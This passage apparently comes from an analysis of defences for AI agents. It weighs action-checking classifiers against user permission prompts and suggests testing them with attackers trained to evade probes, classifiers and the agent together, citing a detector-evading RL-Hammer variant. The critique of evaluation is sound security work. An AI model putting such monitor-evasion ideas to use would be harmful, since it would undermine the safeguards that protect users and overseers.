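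This removes much of the fatigue that Zenity described, and a classifier that checks every action doesn't approve things out of habit. But it makes the user's safety depend on another trained model, which attackers can study. Anthropic's near-zero rates with both classifiers come from attacks that red-teamers wrote against the agent. A much harder test would be an attacker trained to get past the probes, the action classifier and the agent together, like the version of RL-Hammer that Wen and colleagues rewarded for evading detectors.
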